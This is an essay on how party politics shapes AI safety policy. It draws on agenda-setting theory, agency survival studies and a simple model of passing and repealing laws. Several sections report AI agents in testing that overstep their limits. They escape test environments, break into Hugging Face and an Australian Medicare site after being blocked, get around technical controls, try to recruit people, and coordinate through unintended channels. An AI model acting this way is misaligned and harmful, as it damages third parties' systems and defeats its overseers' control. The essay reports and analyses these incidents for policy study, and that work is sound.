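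But a party can be blamed for a policy without defending it. Leicht thought this had happened in the United States by early 2025. Republicans associated AI safety with the Democrats and opposed it for that reason, while few Democrats campaigned on it or protested when Vance attacked it. He called this the "worst of both worlds". An issue stays on the political agenda when a party expects to gain from defending it, and attacks from the other side do not guarantee that any party will.

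Polarization can also damage the institutions themselves. A testing agency depends on people outside government believing its results. Leicht observed that a politician's aides could easily find out which side an expert had taken on California's S.B. 1047, and that many would then discount the expert's views. If a governing party regards an agency as its rivals' project, companies have less reason to share models with it voluntarily, and good testers have less reason to take jobs that may not outlast the next election. A party that later wants to rebuild the agency will have more trouble restoring its reputation for neutrality than its budget.

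Greater attention to AI may not extend to its dangers. For example, the fight over preemption is about which level of government may regulate AI, and parties can argue about that for years without settling what developers should test.

Political speeches also may not get people to act. Battiston and colleagues showed some respondents an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI, automation and jobs by a fictitious politician, with no party named. The pessimistic version raised by 6.7 percentage points the share who wanted politicians to intervene, but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced versions reduced that willingness by 3 and 3.5 points, respectively. When the researchers resurveyed some of the respondents about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared. A champion who gives speeches about AI can therefore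 win agreement fairly easily, but keeping supporters active probably takes an organization.

### Sponsors from both parties, or one committed ally

AI safety advocates disagree about what to do. Some want their colleagues to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. They point to Biden's executive order on AI, which Congress never voted on, so no Republican had a past vote to defend when Trump revoked it. Most federal bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, which one party rarely has.

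Recent evidence suggests that the same message about AI risk can appeal to both conservatives and liberals. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women rated messages as they heard them. One message worked with all of them. It moved from present problems such as jobs and harm to children, to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then to future catastrophe. However, focus groups are small, and none of these participants had to choose between the message and a party leader who rejected it.

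Leicht replies that advocates would have to make concessions to get real support from both parties. Inexpensive bills can pass quietly with votes from both sides, but many safety measures are expensive, which gives one party a reason to fight them. He also doubts that advocates can win Republicans over by calling the same proposals "AI security", since politicians will notice that nothing else has changed. Insisting on a sponsor from each party lets the more reluctant party decide how weak a bill must be, and the early state laws show that the result can be very weak.

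The case for accepting a partisan ally is that a party can make AI safety matter more to voters by campaigning on it. Many people tell pollsters they favor safety rules, but few rank them among their main concerns, so politicians lose little by doing nothing. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) urged politicians in states that had regulated AI to mobilize voters against Trump's order on state laws, which it presented as a favor to industry. On this view, the public is already worried, and advocates who keep the subject out of elections miss the chance to use that concern.

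But allies bring other causes with them. Leicht warned against winning what he called politically poisoned wins, for example by joining environmentalists against data centers or unions against automation. The movement would then be blamed for every unpopular clause in its allies' bills and find it harder to approach the other party later. He also suggested that advocates might distance themselves from state legislation, which he thought unlikely to affect the most powerful developers. That advice now looks too cautious, because California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI bills, and the Illinois bill did not split the parties. An ally may also be out of power for years, while open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones on cyber tasks within months.

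Quiet agreement between the parties may be enough to keep a testing agency funded, but companies would fight a law that let the government block a model's release. Advocates who insist on sponsors from both parties may wait a long time for such a law. If one party passes it alone, the other will probably campaign on repealing it.

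## What an incident changes under each pattern

Most of advocates' proposals have to wait for an event that makes politicians want them, whether the advocates work with one party or both. Such events are fairly common, but most produce no law. The usual explanation comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who asked in a 1984 book why the US federal government takes up some subjects and ignores others.

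### How an event becomes a law

Kingdon divided policymaking into three "streams" that run at the same time and largely independently. In the problem stream, officials and the public notice that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals. The politics stream contains whatever makes politicians willing or unwilling to act, such as elections, lobbying and the public mood. A major new law becomes likely only when all three come together.

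An incident directly affects only the problem stream. It can bring widespread attention to AI within a day, but it doesn't produce a bill or give a government a majority. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress that attention shifts much faster than specialists can produce a workable proposal. Someone therefore usually has to write the proposal before the incident, and most policy windows close before anyone can use them.

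Proposals also need time for what Kingdon called softening. Drafters show them to officials, academics and lobbyists, and trim whatever looks unworkable, too expensive or unacceptable to elected politicians. Senator Wiener softened California's S.B. 53 in this sense by leaving out the shutdown duty that was in the bill Governor Newsom had vetoed.

Attention depends partly on the other streams. Kingdon thought that politicians focus on a problem for longer when they know a solution exists, and that an event has more effect when it confirms an existing worry. A country where experts have spent years warning about AI agents should therefore react more strongly to an accident involving one.

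The proposal that passes after an AI incident may have first been written to solve a different problem. Kingdon built on the "garbage can" theory of organizations. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes that theory as treating problems, solutions, participants and opportunities to make decisions as separate things that combine unpredictably. After an incident, ministers might add a clause to a cybersecurity bill simply because that bill is already before Parliament.

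Kingdon studied Washington, where parties used to be loose. According to *Alive and Kicking at 40* (Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, 2024), parties matter more in parliamentary systems. There they influence the politics stream more than the public mood or interest groups do, and their experts help write proposals. A British party that loses interest in AI safety therefore weakens both the politics stream and the policy stream. Later versions of the theory add a step after a proposal reaches the agenda, in which a minister or leading legislator must build a majority through concessions and package deals.

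The theory explains laws after they pass better than it predicts them. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg mention reviews that found 645 articles applying it between 2000 and 2022, and the vast majority of such work consists of case studies. A researcher who already knows that a law passed can usually find a window that came before it.

### Which disasters changed the law

In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) compared what followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He calls such disasters focusing events. They are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or suggest that worse may come, and affect a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time.

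An organized group of scientists and engineers could offer Congress research and building standards for earthquakes, and in 1977 Congress set up a national program to reduce earthquake damage. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, which strike more often, and Congress mostly discussed relief money. Neither subject divided the parties much, so the difference was mainly whether anyone had a proposal.

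Oil spills and nuclear accidents involved organized opponents, and in those cases visible harm made a large difference. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress had argued for more than a decade about a national spill liability law, partly over whether it should override stricter state laws, which is also the main dispute over AI regulation in Washington now. With oil on the beaches and dead seabirds on television, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 with no votes against the final bill and left the state laws in place. The law took 17 months to pass after the spill, even though Congress had old drafts to work from.

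The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 frightened the country but released little radiation. Opponents of nuclear power called it a near-catastrophe, and the industry could answer that the plant's containment had worked. The federal regulator used its existing powers to tighten its rules, but Congress passed nothing on the scale of the later oil law.

These cases suggest that political division does not prevent a law from passing if a draft already exists and the harm is hard to dispute, and that an ambiguous accident does little to change either side's position. But the cases come from one country, and from a time when the parties in Congress were less divided than they are today. An accident like the Exxon Valdez spill might not lead to a unanimous vote now.

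### The contest over what an event means

People who agree on the facts of a disaster can still disagree about what it shows. With tobacco, this kind of disagreement played out slowly. Cairney and Zahariadis point out that people have described tobacco as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a legal product whose risks adults may choose, and as an epidemic, and that each description favors a different policy. After a crisis, politicians have to settle on a description within days.

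Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2009) studied 15 of these arguments in *Crisis Exploitation*. They distinguish arguments over who is to blame from arguments over whether policy should change. Politicians can frame a crisis as an unfortunate incident that calls for no change, as a threat to basically sound arrangements that need defending, or as proof that those arrangements have failed. If an AI agent broke into a tax office, for example, a minister could blame a badly configured test, ask for more money for the existing cyber defense agency, or propose licenses for developers.

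In the cases studied, officeholders tended to fare better when an expert commission led the official inquiry than when politicians did. A government that wants to play down an AI incident may therefore prefer to have engineers investigate it. But that may also be the right way to find out what happened, so the choice of inquiry is weak evidence of a government's motives.

The party system affects which of these frames gets heard. After a retreat by consensus, both main parties have some reason to call the event an unfortunate incident, because a finding that policy had failed would embarrass them both. Under polarization, each party's frame is settled before the event. The party that defended safety rules will describe a failure of policy, and its rival will describe bad luck or a careless company.

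### Why the window closes

In a 1972 paper, which the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length, the economist Anthony Downs explained why the public loses interest in unsolved problems. At first only experts worry. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become confident that the government can fix the problem quickly. They gradually learn that a solution would be expensive and require sacrifices from large groups. Some get discouraged, others avoid the subject because it frightens them, and many get bored. By then people are usually paying attention to another problem, and for a long time interest in the old one returns only occasionally.

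Downs thought the cycle applied mainly to problems that hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit many other people or a powerful few, and are not exciting in themselves. AI safety has the first two features but fits the third less well. Developers keep releasing models that can do new things, so public attention to AI may return more often than attention to poverty or public transport did.

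He also wrote that the agencies governments create when interest is highest almost always survive its decline and keep working on a smaller budget. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of President Johnson's War on Poverty. But Congress replaced it with a different agency three years after the paper appeared, and abolished the replacement in 1981.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the theory on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an organization. Almost every policy field had a clear peak decade. Activity was highest during or just after the peak of public concern, and in the fields where they could compare, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before. Much of the later activity replaced existing bodies with new ones for the same problem. So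 a burst of attention can permanently enlarge what a government does if somebody founds an organization while it lasts. Because the data are grouped by decade, they cannot show whether a window lasts six weeks or two years, and a reorganized agency may keep doing what it did before.

Party conflict can slow the decline in attention. *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (The Monkey Cage, 2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who argued after a mass shooting in the United States that journalists find it hard to build a story around agreement, so an issue tends to hold their attention only while the parties fight about it. If Hayes is right, an AI incident will stay in the news longer in a polarized country. But longer coverage does not necessarily lead to legislation. Decades of quarrels over American gun control, and repeated attention to it, have produced little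 federal law.

### One incident in two countries

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets into a hospital group's booking system and cancels 40,000 appointments. Two patients die after missing treatment. Investigators find that the national testing agency had asked to examine the model and the developer had refused, as the law allowed.

Suppose also that this happens in two countries with identical testing agencies, which have skilled staff but no power to compel a developer. In one, both main parties promised four years ago to give the agency that power, then let the bill lapse. In the other, one party passed a law granting that power, and its rival repealed it after winning the last election.

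In the country where both parties stopped talking about AI safety, the prime minister can promise a law within days of an incident, because no minister has ever spoken against one and acting would not mean admitting that the opposition had been right. The opposition has no rival plan to protect, so it will probably offer its votes.

Suppose an incident involves an AI model that is still in testing. Officials take out the old draft bill, but it covers models only from the day of release, and the official who wrote it has moved to the transport department. A new version needs months of drafting and consultation. Meanwhile, the large developers offer a voluntary code that they can sign within days, and ministers under pressure to announce something may well accept it. By the time a bill is ready, the press may have moved on to another story, such as a bank failure. The outcome is much better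 if a committee of MPs or a campaign group has kept a draft up to date, because the government can then use it.

In the divided country, the party that passed the old law still has its text, former officials who know how it worked, and a simple explanation of the deaths. It can introduce a bill within a week. But the party that repealed the law is in government, and restoring it would mean accepting blame for the repeal. Its leaders instead say that the developer was careless, that the courts can punish it under existing law, and that the agency might have missed the fault anyway. Most of their voters hear this account first.

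The bill then fails unless some members of the governing party vote for it, which is more likely if the victims included patients from their districts. If the incident had happened a few years earlier or later, with the other party in power, the old law might already have been in force, or the government might have restored it within weeks. If the parties govern about equally often, roughly half of all incidents will happen under a government that wants to act.

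The table applies the five questions about recoverability to the two countries. The times are rough guesses for a parliamentary system, assuming nothing else changes the parties' positions.

| Question | After a retreat by consensus | Under polarization |
|---|---|---|
| What capacity survived? | Testers and software, but few people who understand the draft law | Testers and software, with experts on the law in the party that passed it |
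| What legal power exists? | None, because the bill lapsed | Full power if the champion's law is in force, none after a repeal |
| Who is pressing for action? | Campaigners and a few legislators, until a party joins them | One main party, against the other |
| How many veto points must agree? | The usual number, with few politicians inclined to block | The usual number, with opponents ready to use each one |
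| How long does action take? | Days for a promise, a year or more for a new law, if attention lasts | Weeks or months if the champion has the votes, otherwise until it wins an election |

The weakness left by a retreat by consensus is easier to fix than the one left by polarization. A handful of lawyers and former officials can keep a bill current for years at little cost, whereas nobody knows a reliable way to change the mind of a hostile governing party. But someone has to do this work before an incident, and a retreat by consensus gives people few reasons to do it. Safety policy has better prospects under polarization if the party that supports it often governs, or if the harm is too obvious for the other party to explain away.

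An incident can also change the pattern. The opposition in the quiet country may notice that voters are angry and start a campaign, and the government may respond by attacking the opposition's bill as a threat to investment. The period in which everyone is free to agree may therefore be short, so a government that intends to use it should introduce its bill early.

### The incidents of 2026

Governments faced a real test of this kind in 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced an unusually automated cyberattack on its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the company had been testing how well the models could exploit vulnerable software. The models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which went to the police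 before it knew who was responsible. The immediate damage was limited, and many people called the event a warning shot.

People disagreed at once about how to describe the incident. The word "rogue" in Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026) suggests a machine in revolt. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, rejected the word the next day in Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. He argued that the agent did what its operators had asked and cheated to do it. The break-in is equally real under either description, but people who hear of a rebellion may want limits on what companies can build, while people who hear of cheating on a test may only want better tests.

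Anthropic and AISI also reported incidents that summer. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament on 7 September by Britain's minister for AI, describes what the cases had in common. People gave an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little supervision. Agents got around technical controls, reached real systems they were not supposed to, and sometimes tried to get real people to act for them. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through unintended channels.

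All of this happened during testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced. AISI had left internet access on by design. After detecting its own incident, it stopped the relevant work, investigated, and published the results. The case was awkward for supporters of public testing because a state safety institution had caused the kind of event it exists to prevent.

Narayan told Parliament that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. He also said that the affected organizations had met their own countries' cybersecurity standards. The missing precautions were therefore mainly ones that the people running the agents could have taken. Opponents of a new law can conclude that developers only need to follow good advice, while supporters can argue that following it should be mandatory.

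A more serious incident for governments became public on 23 September, when Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a public website for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. This seems to be the first known case of an AI agent breaking into a government's website, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). The agent had been looking for Australian statistics during an internal evaluation. When the site blocked it, it tried other ways in, reached files that were not public and wrote files to an internal server. Neither the government nor OpenAI found evidence that it had seen patients' records. The agent may also have reached three other government systems, two for health and one for crime statistics, according to *OpenAI's agent hacked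 Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026).

The break-in happened in June. OpenAI discovered it in August, while reviewing its models' unintended behavior, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The public heard almost two weeks later. In Birkland's focusing events, the public and officials find out together. An oil company cannot hide a slick for three months, but an AI developer may be the only one able to find an incident. Without a duty to report it promptly, the developer also has considerable control over when the political argument starts.

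By early October there were reports of agents attacking government bodies in the United States and Canada too. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, counts them among the reasons for growing pressure on the British government to legislate. In a September Politico poll cited by Forlini, two-thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

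People can also use AI to attack computer systems, which is more a matter of crime and espionage than of losing control. Narayan cited AISI tests of how long a cyber task can be before frontier models stop finishing it reliably. Since late 2024 that limit had doubled every five months, and recent models had considerably exceeded the trend.

A gradual rise in such attacks would have no single date or culprit, so it would be a weaker focusing event than the break-in at Hugging Face. But its political effect might last longer, because every company that lost its customers' data would have a reason to ask the government for help.

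## Whether a repaired policy lasts: evidence and a simple model

A safety law passed after an incident helps only as long as later governments keep it working. Political scientists have counted the government agencies and programs that ended and found many, although people in Washington often say that government programs are immortal. If programs were immortal, supporters of AI safety would need just one good policy window.

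### How often American agencies and programs end

Herbert Kaufman's 1976 count, the best-known early one, made federal agencies look more durable than they were because it left out every agency that began after 1923 and closed before 1973. He reported that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended, which seemed to support the saying.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by listing 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997. By 1997, 251 of them had ended. The paper gives this share as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, which is the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The list leaves out advisory bodies, research institutes and the smallest offices, so a body like CAISI might not have been included.

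An agency counted as ended if it disappeared along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name alone was not enough, so AISI and CAISI would both count as surviving. Much of the work of some ended agencies also continued elsewhere. For example, when Congress closed the National Biological Service in the 1990s, most of its staff and work moved to the US Geological Survey.

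Lewis then estimated what raised the risk, using a Cox proportional hazards model, which medical researchers use to study what raises patients' risk of death. An agency's yearly risk of ending was about 67% higher when the sitting president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress as when the parties shared power. If one party had full control when the agency began and the other party later gained full control, the risk more than tripled.

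Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those the executive set up on its own. The Commerce Department founded what is now CAISI without an act of Congress, which would put it in the group more likely to end.

Programs, which are smaller than agencies and easier to cut, show a similar pattern. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed federal domestic programs that began between 1971 and 2003. Congress was most likely to restructure, shrink or end a program when its party makeup differed substantially from that of the Congress that created the program. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that a program has a 4–5% chance of ending or changing into something else in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of programs would not last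 ten years in their original form.

The risk that politicians will end an agency also changes with its age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) argued in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that politicians end an agency only after they have learned something about it. The risk should therefore be low at first, rise as they learn, and fall again for the agencies they decide to keep. A testing body created in 2023 is probably still in the high-risk period.

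### Why broad support may not protect a law

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that significant American laws from diverse coalitions were less durable than those from strong, unified ones, although one might expect support from people with different views to make a law last longer. A unified majority can write what it wants and protect it against later changes. A mixed coalition has to compromise, so several of its members probably still want to change some part of the law.

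Their later work supports the same conclusion. In a project report that Grantome reproduces, they found that laws passed under divided government, when different parties control the presidency and Congress, were amended sooner. This is awkward for AI safety advocates who endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. If Congress traded national safety rules for limits on state laws, it might reopen that compromise within a few years.

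But an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, and a frontier AI law that nobody amended for ten years would almost certainly suffer from drift. Divided government also measures disagreement between parties that have to share power. After a retreat by consensus, the parties may pass a law together because a serious incident has convinced both of them, and the American results are weaker evidence about that situation.

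Whether a law works depends partly on how long people expect it to last. According to the project report, companies have little reason to invest in compliance if they think Congress will soon rescind or revise the rules. An AI developer that expects a repeal after the next election could reasonably hire a few lawyers and put off building a proper system for monitoring its agents, which would weaken the law before any vote to repeal it.

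Complete repeal is less common than talk of it suggests. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, identify only three major drives since 1900 to repeal a domestic measure that Congress had passed. Opponents of Prohibition succeeded in 1933, 14 years after the states had ratified it. Democrats promised in nine party platforms between 1948 and 1980 to repeal all or part of the Taft–Hartley Act, which restricts labor unions, but never did. Republicans failed to repeal President Obama's health insurance law in 2017, when they controlled both houses and the presidency.

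Mayhew and Yan write that in these cases an act of Congress "can be just a first draft", because states, courts and later Congresses keep fighting over it. A party that dislikes an AI law is therefore more likely to loosen it than to repeal it. Congress did this in 2018 when it loosened the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis.

### Reforms that create their own defenders

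In his 2008 book *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik asked why some reforms last even though they benefit the general public and hurt organized interests. Most safety laws are of this kind. He argued that passing a reform does little to determine whether it lasts, and that a reform lasts if it breaks up the institutions that could restore the old policy and leads people to make investments that would lose their value after a reversal.

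Before airline deregulation in 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and routes in the United States. Congress phased out these powers and then closed the board. Meanwhile, airlines reorganized their routes around large hub airports, and new low-cost carriers entered the market. Anyone who wanted the old system back would have had to rebuild the agency and fight companies whose business depended on deregulation.

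In the tax reform of 1986, Congress removed many special exemptions in return for lower rates, and experts of both parties admired the result. But the congressional tax committees kept their power to grant exemptions, and the beneficiaries, taxpayers in general, had no organization to watch the committees. Over the following years, Congress brought many of the exemptions back.

An agency can also gain defenders outside government. *Policy Networks* (2012) argues that an active network of groups around an agency helps it resist abolition. The article covers four federal agencies that Congress tried to abolish in the 1980s and 1990s. Only the National Endowment for the Arts survived. The other three were the Civil Aeronautics Board, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Office of Technology Assessment.

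Of the four, the Office of Technology Assessment is the most like an AI testing institute. It gave Congress expert advice on science and technology for 23 years. In 1995 Congress stopped funding it but did not repeal the law that established it, so anyone who checked only for repeals would have missed the change.

A frontier AI law could be designed to attract defenders. The Illinois bill's requirement for independent audits, for example, would create work for auditing firms, giving them a reason to oppose repeal. A developer that had already paid for a monitoring system might not want a new competitor to operate without one. Insurers could start using audit results when setting prices. Voluntary testing creates fewer such investments, because a company can easily stop cooperating. AISI's free testing software is a partial exception, since other national institutes now rely on it.

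The risk in this approach is that auditors will defend audits whether or not the audits find anything, so a law can become very hard to remove without making anyone safer. Requiring auditors to publish enough of their methods for outsiders to judge them would help.

### What carries over to parliamentary systems

Applied directly to Britain, the American results would suggest that its agencies have short lives. A British change of government usually gives one party full control of government, and that kind of turnover more than tripled the risk that an agency would be terminated in Lewis's data. Britain also has no separate president who can block the new majority.

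Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, tested this on 723 British arm's-length agencies between 1985 and 2008. These agencies do public work at some distance from ministers. The study recorded 420 endings, using a broader definition than Lewis's that included mergers and replacements. It also measured the political distance between the current government and the one that created each agency. This distance had almost exactly zero effect on an agency's risk of ending, and the margin of error ruled out a change in risk of more than about 12% for a typical distance.

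An agency's job mattered far more. Regulators' yearly risk of being closed was about half that of bodies representing consumers or other groups. Expert advisory bodies also seemed somewhat safer than representative ones, but the evidence for that was weaker. Greasley and Hanretty suggest that investors need to trust that a regulator will outlast the government, so closing one has drawbacks for ministers.

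They offer several reasons why a change of party made no difference. British governments may not design agencies to favor their own side. Each party may leave the other's agencies alone because it expects to lose power eventually and wants the same treatment. Agencies may also adjust to new ministers enough to make abolition pointless. If the last explanation is right, survival is less reassuring, because an AI testing agency could stay open by avoiding findings its ministers did not want to hear.

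A new minister may threaten a British agency more than a new governing party does. *The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015) studied executive agencies, which carry out tasks for government departments, between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to make their mark by closing agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. Missing performance targets did not make an agency more likely to be closed, and the replacements performed no better. Agencies that depended less on government budgets were somewhat safer.

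This matters for retreat by consensus because a prime minister can replace a minister at any time, without an election or a change in party policy. AISI is part of a department, so it falls outside the agencies that Greasley and Hanretty counted. It has no statute or regulatory powers, and the Treasury pays for it. If a new minister folded it into another body, the opposition might not notice.

The British results may not hold in every parliament. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization* traces every Swedish executive agency from 1960 to 2014 and argues that governments often reorganize agencies to undo the protections their predecessors built in. Evidence about agencies also may not apply to laws, which parliaments do repeal along party lines, as Australia's did with its carbon price in 2014.

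Maltzman and Shipan's results are even harder to transfer. Divided government has no close equivalent where one party has a majority and strong discipline. Coalitions and powerful second chambers can produce something similar, but we can't assume that the effects are the same size.

### A model of winning and losing a law

These studies give a rough idea of how often governments lose policies. Comparing retreat by consensus with polarization also requires knowing how often governments restore lost policies. A simple model combines the two probabilities.

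If a country starts a term of government without a working frontier AI law, let *a* be the chance that it passes one during the term. If it starts with one, let *b* be the chance that politicians repeal it or make it ineffective during the term, for example by cutting the enforcement budget.

Over many terms, the country must gain a law about as often as it loses one. Let *p* be the share of terms in which it has a law. It then gains a law in a share (1 − *p*) × *a* of all terms and loses one in a share *p* × *b*. Setting these equal gives:

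*p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The average wait for a missing law is 1/*a* terms, just as the average wait for a six when rolling a die is six rolls. By the same reasoning, a law lasts 1/*b* terms on average. The formula for *p* therefore combines recoverability, which depends on *a*, with durability, which depends on *b*.

The values below are invented only to show how the two patterns compare. After a retreat by consensus, no party is pressing for a law, so suppose one can pass only after a visible shock (an incident or a capability shock that the public notices). If the chance of such a shock in a given term is 0.5 and the chance that the government responds with a law is 0.6, then *a* is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. No party is campaigning for repeal either, so let *b* be only 0.10. The country then has a law in 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75 of terms.

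Suppose that under polarization, the champion has enough votes to pass a law in 30% of terms and has a 70% chance of passing one when it does, so *a* is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Its opponents also have the votes they need in 30% of terms, and they then have a 60% chance of repealing or gutting an existing law, so *b* is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Neither side can do much in the remaining terms. The country has a law in 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.18), or about 54%, of terms.

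With these numbers, retreat by consensus does better. The result depends heavily on the shocks, though, as the table shows.

| Invented case | *a* | *b* | Share of terms with a law | Average wait for a missing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, shock chance 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 3.3 terms |
| Consensus, shock chance 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 6.7 terms |
| Consensus, shock chance 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.375 | 16.7 terms |
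| Polarization | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 4.8 terms |

If a visible shock comes in only 10% of terms, the consensus country has a law in 37.5% of terms, well below the polarized country's share. The two shares are equal when the chance of a shock is about 19% per term.

A consensus country replaces a missing law sooner than a polarized one only if the chance of a shock is above 0.35. Between 0.19 and 0.35, it has a law more of the time than the polarized country because it rarely loses one, but it takes longer to replace a law it has lost. In that range, someone who mainly wants a law to last may therefore prefer retreat by consensus, while someone who wants to restore one quickly would prefer polarization.

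### How much depends on the invented numbers

The value of *b* under polarization is plausible. Patashnik's figure of 4–5% a year for young American programs is equivalent to 15–19% over a four-year term, a range that includes the model's 18%. The consensus value of 10% is more doubtful, because a country that let its first AI law lapse through neglect could easily let its second lapse the same way.

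Suppose *b* is 0.18 in the consensus country as well. With a shock chance of 0.5, it still has a law in about 63% of terms, more than the polarized country. But the break-even shock chance rises from 0.19 to 0.35. If worse neglect raises *b* to about 0.26, the consensus country has no advantage even with a shock chance of 0.5.

The model also suggests where advocates' efforts could help most. In a consensus country, the most useful step is probably to keep a draft law up to date. At a shock chance of 0.25, raising the chance of a response from 0.6 to 0.8 increases the share of terms with a law from 0.60 to 0.67. In a polarized country, making the law harder to remove may help more. Halving *b* from 0.18 to 0.09, perhaps by giving companies and auditors reasons to defend the law, raises the share from 0.54 to 0.70.

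A shock can affect policy only if people know about it, and the public may never hear of an incident like the Medicare break-in unless the developer reports it. A duty to report incidents would let politicians respond to more of them. This duty should therefore help more in a country where parties act only after a shock than in one where a champion is already pressing for a law.

Given the several incidents of 2026, the chance of a visible shock per term might now be close to 1. If the chance of a response stayed at 0.6, the consensus country would have a law in about 86% of terms. But that chance might fall, because people get used to repeated incidents, especially when the damage is small, and a government that ignored the first three may find it easier to ignore the fourth.

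### What the model leaves out

The comparison is unfair to polarization because it leaves out that shocks can help a partisan champion too. The Exxon Valdez spill ended a long deadlock in Congress. Suppose a shock gives the champion a 0.2 chance of winning enough votes from the other side in terms when it would otherwise fall short. With a shock chance of 0.5, this adds 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.07 to *a*, and the polarized country has a law in about 0.61 of terms. The break-even point rises only slightly, from 0.19 to 0.22. A larger effect would raise it further, and it is hard to say how many politicians would cross party lines today.

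The model also treats each term as independent, but parties tend to stay in power for several terms. Britain had Conservative governments from 1979 to 1997 and then Labour governments until 2010. A polarized country could have a law for 13 years and then none for 18, and these long stretches would not be visible in the long-run average. Failures may persist in a consensus country as well, because a government that fails to act after one shock may lose the officials it would need after the next.

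The model also counts all laws as equally strong. It would count California's S.B. 53 as a full recovery, although that law was weaker than the bill it replaced. A party that champions safety policy and has a secure majority may pass a stronger law than two cautious parties would agree on, so a polarized country might be better protected overall even if it has a law in force less of the time.

The most serious objection is that a missing law may take too long to pass. Even in the favorable consensus case, the average wait is 3.3 terms, or about 13 years if each term lasts four years. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones far faster. For a country that starts without a law, the chance of getting one in the next term therefore matters more than the country's average over a century. That chance is 0.30 in the favorable consensus case, 0.21 under polarization, and 0.06 under consensus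 when shocks are rare.

These chances also assume that the shock leaves a government able to respond. A stolen database or a cancelled hospital appointment can lead to a better law. But if the first shock large enough to make politicians act were an engineered pandemic, the law would come only after people had died.

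## Financial regulation before and after the 2008 crisis

Britain and the United States both relaxed their supervision of banks before 2008, with little argument between their main parties. After the financial crisis hit both countries, Britain rebuilt its rules mostly by agreement, while the American parties divided over theirs. This is one of the closest available comparisons between repair by consensus and repair under polarization, though two countries can't provide the evidence an experiment would.

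### Loosening by agreement

The Glass–Steagall Act of 1933 largely separated American deposit-taking banks from securities firms. Congress removed the main remaining barriers with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which let banks, securities firms and insurers belong to the same corporate group. The final votes were 90 to 8 in the Senate and 362 to 57 in the House, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Major Financial Services Legislation, The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act*. President Clinton, a Democrat, signed the act. In the Congressional Record's *Financial Services Modernization Act of 1999* (1999), the Republican Senate leader, Trent Lott, said that administrations of both parties had attempted the reform during his 27 years in Congress.

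The parties had to negotiate before the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act could pass. In *Conference Report on S. 900, Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act*, LaFalce (1999), a Democratic congressman, recalled that the House had passed its own version by 343 to 86, while the Senate's first bill was partisan. Congress also deregulated publicly, so the act only partly fits the definition of retreat by consensus. How agencies used the powers they still had was less visible.

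Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the crash. In January 2011 the commission blamed more than 30 years of deregulation and self-regulation, which successive administrations and Congresses had supported. But it also found that regulators had powers they did not use. The Federal Reserve could have set standards for mortgage lending, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could have made the big investment banks hold more capital. The commission said that agencies lacking authority could have asked for it.

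Only the six Democrats among the ten commissioners endorsed the report (Insurance Journal, 2011). But on this point they criticized their own party's record as well as the other's, which makes the finding harder to dismiss as a partisan attack.

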